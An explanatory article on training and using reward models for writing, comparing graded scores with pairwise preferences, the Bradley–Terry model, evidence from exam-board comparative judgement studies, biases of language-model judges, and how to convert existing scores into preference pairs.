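# Applying reward models trained on short scored texts to long essays and preference pairs

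## What changes between scoring a paragraph and comparing two essays

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from judgements of quality to score a text or pick the better of two. Developers usually build one by further training a language model, a program that has learnt to predict and produce text. The judgements come from people (professional writers, paid annotators, users of a chatbot) or from another language model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a reward model as a function that takes a task, a response and any supporting material, and typically returns a single number for the response's quality.

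Reward models are used for writing because good writing is hard to specify. Code can be tested by running it, but no comparable check exists for an essay. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from people's preferences, describes the reward model as a proxy for preferences that nobody can write down as a formula. Its score is an estimate of what readers would think, and it can be wrong.

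Problems arise when people train a model on one kind of judgement and use it for another. For example, in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained one version of their model to predict quality scores from 1 to 10 for single paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. The training set included AI-written paragraphs and the same paragraphs after a professional had edited them. They then tested the model on choosing the better-written text in a pair, where some texts were 1,500 to 3,000 words long.

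### What people use reward models for

One use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A writing model produces N drafts from the same instruction, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring draft. As Lambert points out, this doesn't change the writing model itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model this way to choose among several edited versions of a paragraph.

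The other use is training a writing model. The writing model produces drafts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the writing model to make high-scoring drafts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new drafts. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used this method to train a model to write very long texts. For each request, they collected a group of drafts, subtracted the group's average reward from each draft's reward, and divided by the spread of the group's rewards, so that only drafts scoring above the group's average were reinforced. A reward model's mistakes matter more here than in selection, where a mistake results in one poor draft. If a mistake recurs during training, it can become a persistent flaw in the writing model.

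### Graded scores and preference pairs

A graded score is a number given to one text on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. It is useful only if judges agree on what the numbers mean, so careful projects describe each one. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work fit for publication. A 2 meant competent but predictable writing, like a well-written but ordinary university essay, and a 1 meant formulaic writing, like middle-school work. A 0 meant a text that was fundamentally flawed or off topic. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference like these.

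A preference pair is two texts with a label marking the better one. The label does not record how much better that text is, or whether either text is good. Lambert notes that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, so two bad essays can form a valid pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider this a drawback, because an annotator who must choose between two bad texts cannot reject both.

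Scores are easy to convert into preference pairs, since an essay with an 8 beats an essay with a 6. But the scores cannot be recovered from a pair, because knowing only that A beat B does not reveal whether they scored 8 and 6 or 3 and 1.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to get a score for each text from a set of preference pairs. It converts the difference between two texts' hidden quality values into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. The model assumes that every text has a hidden strength greater than zero, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A text three times as strong as another is preferred in three out of four comparisons on average.

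Strengths are awkward to work with because they can never be negative. The remedy is to write each strength as exp(r), where exp is the exponential function and r can be any number at all. A's share then becomes exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the gap between the two values enters the formula. For gaps of 0, 1 and 2 it works out as follows.

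| Gap (rA − rB) | exp(−gap) | Probability that a judge prefers A | Probability that a judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 / 2.000 = 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1 / 1.368 = 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 1 / 1.135 = 88% | 12% |

Each extra point of difference between the two scores multiplies the odds in A's favour by about 2.7. The probability that A is preferred approaches 100% but never reaches it, which allows for judges who disagree or make mistakes.

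If A has the value 3 and B the value 2, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1 and the probability at 73%. The same holds for any constant c, because (rA + c) − (rB + c) = rA − rB. The values therefore have no fixed zero, and you can't tell from a 3 alone whether an essay is good. The unit does have a meaning, because doubling every value would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, and a 73% preference into an 88% one.

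Training pairs normally contain two responses to the same instruction, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each instruction would fit the data equally well. So an essay on war poetry with a reward of 3 is not necessarily better than an essay on public libraries with a reward of 2.

A 1-to-10 scale is meant to have a fixed point, which Bradley–Terry values lack. A 7 is supposed to mean the same thing for every text, so adding 2 to every score would be an error. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction between training with the Bradley–Terry objective, which constrains only relative differences, and training on ratings, which aims at absolute scores. The 1-to-10 scale doesn't give the probability that a reader would prefer a 7 to a 6. Readers might agree almost unanimously that the 7 is better, or they might split nearly evenly, so putting the one-point gap into the Bradley–Terry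 formula to get 73% would be unjustified without further evidence.

If all the drafts answer the same instruction, neither best-of-N selection nor subtracting the group's average score, as Wu and colleagues do, needs the reward model's scores to have a fixed zero. Best-of-N selection only picks the highest-scoring draft, and subtracting the average removes any constant that all the scores share.

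### Two kinds of reward model

A sequence classifier is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for a text. The model processes the text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each token it computes a representation, a long list of numbers that reflects the text up to that point. In the common design that Lambert describes, the added layer converts the last token's representation into a single number. Despite the name, this kind of classifier outputs only that number, without a class label or an explanation.

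A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement, often after reasoning in words. A program then extracts the score or choice from its output. Wei and colleagues built one that first lists criteria for the request, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card, and then names the better of two texts. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran generative models in two modes for *Long-form RewardBench*, a test set for reward models. In scoring mode, the model gave each response its own score. In selection mode, it saw all the candidates together and named the best.

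The same sequence classifier design can be trained on graded scores (a score-trained model) or on preference pairs (a pair-trained model). The difference is in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In both cases, the usual sequence classifier scores one text at a time, so a preference between two essays comes from comparing their scores.

When a model scores each text separately, the scores always put the texts in a consistent order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. A model that reads two texts together and judges each pair independently can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tests its judges for this circular pattern.

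### Length, complexity and form of judgement

Moving from scored paragraphs to pairs of essays involves three separate changes. In a length shift, the model judges texts that are longer or shorter than those it learnt from. In a complexity shift, it judges texts whose quality is harder to assess because of their structure, argument, genre or skill. In a change of format, the form of judgement changes, here from giving one text a graded score to choosing between two.

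A hypothetical example shows how the two tasks differ. A reward model has been trained on 250-word paragraphs of plain argument, each scored from 1 to 10. A student writes 250 words on why the town library should open on Sundays, giving one reason and one example. This text is similar in length and style to the model's training data.

Suppose the student extends the piece to 1,000 words by adding three more reasons, each in a self-contained paragraph as simple as the original, and asks for a score out of ten. This is almost entirely a length shift, because the text is four times as long but the argument is no harder to follow and the question has the same form.

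Suppose instead that the student rewrites the piece as satire but keeps to 250 words and still wants a score out of ten, so only the complexity changes. The speaker is now a councillor who denounces Sunday opening, and the councillor's weak objections make the case for it. A judge who takes the words at face value will misread the piece.

To change only the format, the student could put the original 250 words beside a classmate's 250 words, equally plain and on the same subject, and ask which is better. A score-trained model can answer by scoring each text separately and comparing the results. If it returns 7.2 and 6.9, it has chosen the first, although its training included no information about how often readers would agree with that choice.

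In practice, a length shift tends to bring some complexity shift with it. The 1,000-word version adds some requirements whatever the student intends, since its four reasons need a sensible order and must not repeat or contradict one another. Huang and colleagues list coherence, consistency of information and overall structure among the particular problems of long texts. Wei and colleagues draw a stronger contrast for creative writing, where they think long narratives depend on structure across the whole and short pieces on vivid local expression. A complexity shift is less likely to bring a length shift, as the satire shows.

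Comparing two essays can cancel an error caused by their length. Suppose a score-trained model marks every 1,000-word essay two points too low because its training included no essays that long. Its scores for these essays are all wrong, but its choice between any two of them is unaffected because both lose the same two points. The error doesn't cancel if one essay is long and the other short, or if the size of the error varies from essay to essay.

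A shift in length from the training data is also different from a difference in length within a pair. Two essays of 3,000 words each are much longer than a model's training paragraphs, but neither is longer than the other. Two paragraphs of 150 and 400 words may both resemble the training data, but the gap between them allows length bias, a tendency to score a text higher because it is longer. Ying and colleagues limited this gap by rejecting pairs whose lengths differed greatly. They also screened out texts with serious errors and kept pairs that differed in qualities such as originality, style and emotional effect, which makes the pairs hard to judge even when the texts are short.

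### How long is "long"?

Researchers often measure texts in tokens, which do not correspond exactly to words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives 100 tokens as roughly 75 English words, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80. By these estimates, a 1,000-word essay is roughly 1,250 to 1,700 tokens. The count varies with the model and the language.

This literature has no agreed definition of "long." Huang and colleagues include any response of at least 200 tokens (about 150 words), and their longest is 36,545 tokens (about 27,000 words). Wu and colleagues use "ultra-long" for writing that extends over thousands of words, and they allowed their model up to 14,000 tokens. Jahan and colleagues set no word count. They define a long-form question as one that needs a detailed explanation in several sentences, and they list half a dozen earlier definitions that do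 not agree.

In some work, "long" refers to the material a judge must read alongside the question, not to the response being judged. The test set in *LongRM* (2025) measures how reward models cope with this kind of long context, and the responses may be brief. Even studies that both measure the response can label the same length differently. A 300-word paragraph falls well within the length range of Chakrabarty and colleagues' short training texts, but at about 400 tokens it is twice the minimum length for Huang and colleagues' long-form test.

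## Choosing between graded scores and pairwise comparisons

Anyone collecting judgements for a reward model must ask judges for either graded scores or choices between pairs of texts. Exam boards face the same decision when they mark essays, and much of the best evidence comes from their careful experiments on school examinations.

One argument for pairwise comparisons is that judges need an idea of good writing but don't have to learn a scale. A judge who gives scores has to learn what each number means, and the descriptions leave room for disagreement. In one mark scheme for GCSE English Language, an exam that students in England take at about 16, the top level requires "precise and subtle" vocabulary and the next level down requires "sometimes ambitious" vocabulary. Two examiners can easily draw the line between those levels in different places.

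Comparisons also remove the difference between harsh and lenient markers. If one examiner marks every essay two points lower than a colleague would, that examiner's students are at a disadvantage, but the harshness doesn't affect which of two essays the examiner thinks is better. Comparisons can separate texts that a scale groups together. Two essays that both get a 7 may differ in quality, and a judge who sees them side by side can say which is better.

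Unlike a comparison, a score requires reading only one text, and it indicates how good that text is. If a writing model produces eight poor drafts, a judge comparing them will still pick a winner, but a judge scoring them can give them all low scores, so the user can discard them and start again.

### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement is an assessment method in which judges compare pairs of scripts and a statistical model builds a scale from their choices. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone laid the basis for it in 1927, when he suggested that people may be more consistent when they compare two things than when they assess one alone. He assumed that the apparent quality of a thing varies a little each time someone looks at it, following a bell curve. If A is only slightly better than B, B will still win some comparisons, but it will almost never win if A is much better.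 The share of comparisons that A wins therefore shows how far apart the two are in quality. Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula also estimates this difference from the share of wins, using a slightly different curve.

*Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exam regulator Ofqual, traces how pairwise comparison reached schools. Exam researchers used it from the 1990s to check whether different exams set the same standard. In the early 2000s, Alastair Pollitt and others began promoting it as a replacement for marking.

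In a typical exercise, each judge sees two scripts side by side and picks the better one. Each script appears in perhaps 10 or 20 pairs, spread across many judges. Judges don't have to compare every script with every other, because if they have compared A with B and B with C, the model can place A and C on the same scale.

The usual check on the result is scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the final values comes from real differences between the scripts rather than from error. A value of 1 would mean no error. Researchers have suggested minimums of .70 for low-stakes assessment and .90 for high-stakes.

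Comparative judgement of writing often reaches these levels. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews earlier studies and adds two experiments on second-language essays. Among the studies it reviews, Wheadon and colleagues (2020) assessed more than 55,000 texts by primary school pupils, with average reliabilities between .85 and .91 for the different year groups. Steedle and Ferrara (2016) reached about .89 on argumentative essays by American high school students, and their results correlated at .66 with scores from a rubric (a list of criteria with a description of each level). Sims and colleagues (2020) reached about .90 on 60 essays by learners of English after only 11 comparisons per text, with a correlation above .90. Şahin (2021) had weaker results on 35 texts by learners, with a reliability of .72 after about 20 comparisons per text and a correlation of .51 with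 rubric scores.

Most earlier studies of second-language writing used texts of 250 words or fewer, by writers of widely differing ability. The two new experiments used essays averaging 569 and 610 words, by writers of more similar ability. Reliability was .82 in both, and the correlations with rubric scores were .67 and .68. Judges needed 25 comparisons per text to pass a reliability of .80 in one experiment and 20 in the other. The longer texts or the narrower range of ability may have made judging harder, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. The review considers the range of ability the likelier cause.

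A high reliability figure can also be misleading. Some software uses the results so far to choose each new pair, so judges mostly compare scripts of similar quality. In Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), this adaptive method had a reliability of .97, against .72 for random pairs of the same essays. But the way the software chose pairs had inflated the .97, and the adaptive results predicted the students' other English marks less well than the results from random pairs did.

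### Does comparing improve people's judgement?

Benton and Gallacher asked why comparative judgement works. One explanation, from Thurstone, is that people are better at comparing than at marking. Another is that each script gets a dozen or more judgements from different people, while an ordinary exam essay gets one mark from one examiner.

They had unusually good data for separating the two, because researchers had already assessed the same 150 GCSE English essays, each about 500 words long, in several ways. In one, 16 examiners compared random pairs of essays, and each essay received an average of 13.4 judgements. In another, 17 different examiners each marked all 150 essays in the ordinary way.

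Benton and Gallacher then used the marks to simulate the comparison exercise. For each pair of essays a judge had compared, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 markers had given those essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. If the marks were equal, they picked a winner at random. They replaced every real comparison in this way, keeping the same pairs and using a different marker for each judge, and ran the same statistical model on the result.

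To see which results were best, they measured how well each set predicted the students' marks on separate English coursework. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of results put the students in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| How the essays were judged | Correlation with coursework marks |
|---|---|
| One mark per essay | .482 |
| Average of two marks | .556 |
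| Pairs rebuilt from marks | .562 |
| Real comparisons of random pairs | .572 |
| Average of 17 marks | .660 |

The real comparisons did clearly better than a single mark but barely better than the rebuilt pairs. On a second measure, the students' English Literature results, the rebuilt pairs did slightly better than the real ones. The gain over a single mark came from collecting more judgements and combining them well, and putting two essays side by side seems to have added little or nothing to these examiners' judgement.

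Part of the benefit is available without extra judgements. When Benton and Gallacher adjusted each examiner's marks for harshness and spread, the correlation for a single mark rose from .482 to .512. People who collect graded scores for a reward model can make the same adjustment, as long as they record who gave each score and each annotator scores a similar mix of texts.

Holmes and colleagues reached a compatible result with history essays. They took 60 answers to each of three questions from AS-level exams, which students usually take at 17. Teams of 12 to 15 examiners compared pairs of answers online and also ranked all 60 answers, using six or seven example answers that marked out the scale. Smaller teams had marked the same answers with a mark scheme.

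Sorting did not make individual examiners more reliable. Their orders correlated with the principal examiner's order at .59 on average, against .57 for marking, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers combined all the examiners' judgements, marking, sorting and comparing pairs produced very similar orders, with correlations between .84 and .94. All three also predicted the students' marks on another history paper about equally well.

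Neither study shows that comparing texts is worse than scoring them. Comparisons are simple and quick to make, which helps when a project needs many judgements. But ten graded scores per text may provide data of similar quality to ten comparisons per text, and the scores also show how good each text is.

### The cost of comparing essays

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, timed three marking methods. They used 450 handwritten GCSE English essays, with a separate set of 150 for each method so that markers would not speed up by recognising essays. Fifteen experienced markers compared pairs and sorted packs of ten essays from best to worst. Ten of them also used Walland and Benton's simplified mark scheme, choosing one level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, without giving an exact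 mark within the level. The last column of the table gives the correlation with the same students' marks on a similar essay in another exam paper.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 22 | not measured | .60 to .64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 8 | .63 | .62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 23 | .84 | .71 |
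| Packs of ten | 3 | 23 | .80 | .58 |
| Pairs | 4 | 18 | .38 | .61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 46 | .75 | .71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 85 | .87 | .74 |

Three quick marks per essay took about as long as one full mark and predicted the second essay better. Comparisons took twice as many hours to predict it equally well. The reliability figures for levels and pairs are calculated differently, so the correlations and hours are a safer basis for choosing between the methods. The correlations still require some caution, because each method was used on a different set of essays and the differences between the three new methods were not statistically significant.

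Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, found a similar difference in rater time with 183 short descriptions by Belgian primary school pupils. Two raters scored every text against five example texts of known quality, and their average scores had a reliability of .91. Six trained raters compared pairs of the same texts, with about 15 comparisons per text, and reached a reliability of .82. Each rater worked for roughly four hours, so scoring took about 8 hours in total and comparing took about 24. The scores bunched in the middle of the scale, though, while the values from comparisons were more evenly spread. The example texts also have to suit the task, so a new writing task needs a new set.

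Ofqual's study is more favourable to comparisons. Holmes and colleagues estimate that five comparisons per answer would predict as well as double marking in less than half the time, but they did not time the marking and assumed it took about as long as sorting. Five comparisons per answer is also close to the point where their statistical model stopped working, so they recommend collecting more as a safety margin.

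Published guidance ranges from 10 to 37 comparisons per text, depending on the reliability required. A meta-analysis of 49 assessments, cited by Bouwer and colleagues, found that when pairs were chosen at random, a reliability of .70 required an average of 12 comparisons per text and .80 required 17.

Each comparison counts towards two essays, so 150 essays with 10 comparisons each need 150 × 10 / 2 = 750 pairs, and with 37 comparisons each they need 2,775. Judges read both essays in every pair, which makes 1,500 to 5,550 readings, compared with 300 for double marking.

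Short essays are quick to compare, which makes up for much of this. Benton and Gallacher's judges took 3.5 minutes per pair, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking one essay took about 7 minutes. At a reading speed of about 300 words a minute, the judges spent nearly all of their time reading, while the markers seem to have spent about 5 of their 7 minutes deciding the marks.

The advantage shrinks as texts get longer, because reading time grows while the time spent deciding on a mark probably grows much less. At the same reading speed, a 2,400-word essay takes about eight minutes to read. If deciding on a mark still takes 5.25 minutes, the total times for 150 essays are as follows.

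| Method | Essays of 500 words | Essays of 2,400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Double marking (300 readings) | 35 hours | 66 hours |
| 10 comparisons per script (1,500 readings) | 44 hours | 200 hours |
| 37 comparisons per script (5,550 readings) | 162 hours | 740 hours |

At 10 comparisons per script, pairwise comparison costs a quarter more than double marking for the short essays and three times as much for the long ones. These figures are rough, because judges may not reread all of an essay when they see it for the fifth time, and marking a long essay may take more thought than marking a short one. Still, a team with a fixed budget for labelling long essays will usually get more from having two or three people score each one than from comparisons.

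These requirements apply to building a full scale, which isn't necessary for training a reward model. The model can learn from thousands of essays that each appear in only one or two pairs. But each pair of long essays still takes 16 minutes to read, and scoring both essays gives more information than a single preference label.

### Language models as markers

Language models can judge essays by marking or comparing them, but their marks tend to bunch in the middle. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year university bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. The models marked seven criteria under four sets of instructions, and the researchers combined the criterion marks into an overall mark. The models were fairly consistent when re-marking the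 same essay, but their marks varied less than the academics' under all four sets of instructions. The researchers estimate that a model would give about 16 points more than a human to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 13 points fewer to one the human marked at 80. Showing the models examples of human marks and feedback helped only a little.

Some of that gap would appear with any second marker. Only one academic had marked each essay, and unusually high marks often come from generous markers, so a colleague's mark would tend to be less extreme too. Still, other researchers have seen the same bunching. Kay and colleagues cite Talmi and colleagues (2026), who found that four language models gave middling marks to 761 psychology essays. In *MAGIC* (2025), Google's small Gemma 3 12B model marked essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, and its marks stayed close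 to the average while human markers used the whole scale.

A model can bunch its marks together and still pick the better of two essays. If it turns human marks of 50, 65 and 80 into 62, 66 and 70, the order is still right. But small random errors can reverse two marks that are close together, and whole-number marks often tie. Spreading the marks more widely or matching the human average more closely does not guarantee a better order. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), example essays brought the models' average mark closer to the human average, but the models ranked the essays no better than chance. The human markers hardly agreed with one another, so there was no dependable order to match.

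In studies that tested both methods, language models often ordered texts better by comparing pairs than by scoring each text. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites Shibata and Miyamura (2025), who used Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model to assess essays by learners of English. Agreement with human scores was 0.021 when the model scored each essay and 0.633 when it compared pairs, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure also penalises scores that are in the right order but too high or too low, so the difference in ordering alone may be smaller.

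*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. The answers were written at three quality levels, so the researchers knew the intended order. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, the lawyers' comparisons recovered that order almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' orderings better when it compared answers than when it used the rubric.

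The lawyers' result seems to conflict with Benton and Gallacher's finding that marks are as informative as comparisons. One possible reason is that the exam markers were experienced and had a well-tested mark scheme, whereas a rubric for legal work may miss much of what lawyers value. *SoK* also reports a test on US exams in which a judge that used the rubric to compare answers did only as well as one that used it to score them. The quality of the rubric may therefore matter as much as the choice between scoring and comparing.

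No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement for schools, switched from asking language models for marks to asking them to compare pairs after its own trials. In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the company says that the models made baffling errors when giving marks and often disagreed with the human consensus. It reports that the models' paired comparisons matched 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers in an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment*, in Schools Week, covers an earlier trial with 5,251 pupils, for which the company reported 81% agreement and said that teachers had agreed with one another 87% of the time in a similar assessment.

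These figures come from the company that sells the service. It has not published comparable figures for its attempt at marking, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The agreement rate also depends on which pairs the judges see, because any competent judge will agree with teachers about a strong essay and a weak one. The rate would be lower if every pair were close in quality.

### What a move to pairs gives up

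Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark for language models also switched from graded scores to pairwise comparisons. Each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. Originally, seven language models scored each story from 0 to 10 with a 16-question rubric. In later versions, language models compare pairs of stories, and a method based on Thurstone's converts the results into ratings.

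Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page in the research group's collection of benchmark results, describes a drawback of the new ratings, which are centred on zero and depend on which writing models are compared. Adding a strong model can change the other models' ratings even though their stories are the same. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks and needs scores with a fixed meaning, so it stopped updating its copy after the last 0-to-10 results, from August 2025.

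Developers of reward models can run into the same problem. If they compare the drafts within one set this month and within a new set next month, the two sets of ratings have no common zero, so an average of 0.5 in both months doesn't mean that the writing stayed equally good. Including some of the old drafts in the new comparisons solves this by linking the two scales. No More Marking says in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that it links all its assessments so that schools can follow scores over time.

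Comparing drafts with a language model can also take many more judgements than scoring them. Scoring eight drafts takes eight judgements, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the model judges each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament would find a winner in seven comparisons, but one mistake could eliminate the best draft. A sequence classifier avoids the extra judgements even if it was trained on pairs, because it scores each draft separately.

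### When comparing amplifies a judge's biases

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists three biases that earlier research found in language models that compare texts: the order of the answers affects the choice, longer answers tend to win, and models favour their own writing. Evaluators usually deal with the first, called position bias, by asking for each judgement twice with the texts swapped, as No More Marking does. This doubles the cost, and it doesn't correct a preference for some quality in the text itself, such as length.

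Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparing answers makes this kind of preference worse. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a language model chose. They then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the facts, and asked for a new judgement. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and the rewrites affected the larger ones at least as much as the smaller ones.

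A low rate of reversals is not enough to show that scoring is better. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a judgment, and scores on a 7-point scale leave many ties. On answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise comparison produced them in only 2% to 7%. Ties were correct there, but they would be unhelpful when one draft is slightly better.

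Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues addresses this objection. They paired an answer that followed all its instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, so one answer was plainly better. Both methods usually picked the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Graded scoring was almost unaffected.

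Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better method depends on the texts. They used one set of ordinary chatbot answers and another in which the worse answer looked polished but failed to do what the user had asked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model agreed with people.

| Judge | Polished but wrong answers: scoring | Polished but wrong answers: comparing | Ordinary answers: scoring | Ordinary answers: comparing |
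|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Pairwise comparison did better than scoring on ordinary answers for every model, but worse on deceptive ones. On deceptive answers, it trailed by 16 points for the weakest model and 2 for the strongest. All four models are old, so current judges may lose even less, but four models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. On the ordinary answers, the researchers also used the models' ratings without adjustment, on a coarse scale where two answers can easily tie. These ties may have counted against scoring when people preferred one of the answers.

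The judges' explanations suggest that comparisons can go wrong even when the model identifies the worse answer's weaknesses. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice, and 64 of them described those weaknesses correctly. The researchers therefore had the model analyse each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two using both analyses. On the deceptive answers, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, the same as for scoring. On the ordinary answers, it fell from 67% to 64%, still higher than for scoring.

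Both studies used chatbot answers, and their deceptive examples were mostly answers that failed to follow instructions. Essays can often mislead in similar ways, such as when a confident tone accompanies a weak argument. But these experiments rely on separating style from quality, which is harder to do with essays. Assertiveness is irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs, but a confident voice can be part of what makes an essay good.

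A generative reward model that reads two essays together can show these biases every time it chooses between them. A sequence classifier reads one essay at a time, so position can't affect its score. But if a language model picked the winners in the classifier's training pairs, and picked confident prose too often, the classifier can learn that preference and apply it to every essay it scores.

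## Turning existing scores into preference pairs

Many teams already have graded scores, from an earlier project or a published dataset, but need preference pairs to train or test a reward model. Instead of paying for new judgements, they can take two essays on the same prompt (the question or instruction the writer was given) and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench, the test set in *Beyond Correctness*, from scores in a similar way. The conversion costs almost nothing, but some of the labels will be wrong, and others will differ from what a judge would choose when comparing the two essays directly.

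### The conversion step by step

Suppose a team has six essays scored out of 10. Four answer prompt A and scored 8, 6.5, 6 and 6. The other two answer prompt B and scored 7.5 and 4.

The team starts by grouping the essays by prompt. Six essays make 15 possible pairs, but eight of those would compare an essay on prompt A with one on prompt B. The team leaves these out because one prompt may be harder than the other, and because developers mostly use reward models to choose between answers to the same prompt. Seven pairs remain, six from A and one from B.

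Before comparing scores, the team has to correct for each marker's severity. Suppose a harsh marker averages 5.5 and a lenient one averages 7.5 on a similar mix of essays. A 6 from the harsh marker is half a point above that marker's average, while a 7 from the lenient marker is half a point below, so the essay with the 6 is probably better. Subtracting each marker's average from their scores corrects for this. Dividing the result by the spread of that marker's scores also corrects for some markers using more of the scale than others. Alternatively, the team could pair only texts scored by the same marker, so that severity cancels out, but this works only if markers have scored several texts for each prompt.

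If the six scores already include this correction, the seven pairs are as follows.

| Prompt | Scores | Gap | With a minimum gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 6.5 | 1.5 | keep |
| A | 8 and 6 (first essay) | 2 | keep |
| A | 8 and 6 (second essay) | 2 | keep |
| A | 6.5 and 6 (first essay) | 0.5 | drop |
| A | 6.5 and 6 (second essay) | 0.5 | drop |
| A | 6 and 6 | 0 | drop (tie) |
| B | 7.5 and 4 | 3.5 | keep |

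The usual training loss for pairs requires a winner in each pair, so developers generally drop ties. They could also count a tie as half a win for each text, which trains the model to score the two equally, or pay someone to compare the tied texts directly. The minimum gap removes pairs whose scores are so close that their order may be due to chance. Here it removes two pairs and leaves four.

The essay with the 8 appears in three of those four pairs and wins every time. A model that sees it so often may learn to recognise that essay rather than what makes it good. Four essays on one prompt make six pairs, but twenty make 190, with each essay in 19 of them, so one popular prompt can dominate the training data. Limiting the number of pairs per text helps with both problems. In the example, a limit of two removes one of the pairs with the 8, leaving three pairs in total.

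The team should also split the training and test data by prompt, keeping everything written for prompt A on the same side, including different drafts of one essay. If one pair with the text that scored 8 went into training and another into the test, the model could get the test pair right because it had memorized the winner. The team should check for overlap between its training prompts and public test sets too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found after submitting their paper that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts shared a run of seven words with prompts in their test set. When they retrained without those prompts, accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%, so the overlap had done little harm.

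### How often the labels are wrong

A score is partly luck, because another marker, or the same marker on another day, might have given a different one. Suppose each score has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. If one essay is truly 1 point better, the scores come out in the wrong order when this error is more than 1 point in the wrong direction. That is 0.71 standard deviations, which happens 24% of the time. Averaging several markers' scores for each essay reduces the error.

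| True gap | Reversed with one marker per essay | Reversed with three markers per essay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% |
| 1 | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | under 1% |

The true gap is unknown in practice, and the gap between two scores tends to exaggerate it, because a high score is often partly luck. If the true quality of the essays also has a standard deviation of 1 point, then on average half of any observed gap is error. With one marker per essay, two essays whose scores differ by 1 point are ranked in the wrong order 31% of the time, and two whose scores differ by 2 points are ranked in the wrong order 16% of the time.

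Raising the minimum score gap gives cleaner labels but leaves fewer pairs, and those that remain are easier to judge. Losing the close pairs is a particular concern for best-of-N selection, where the reward model must often choose between drafts of similar quality from the same writing model.

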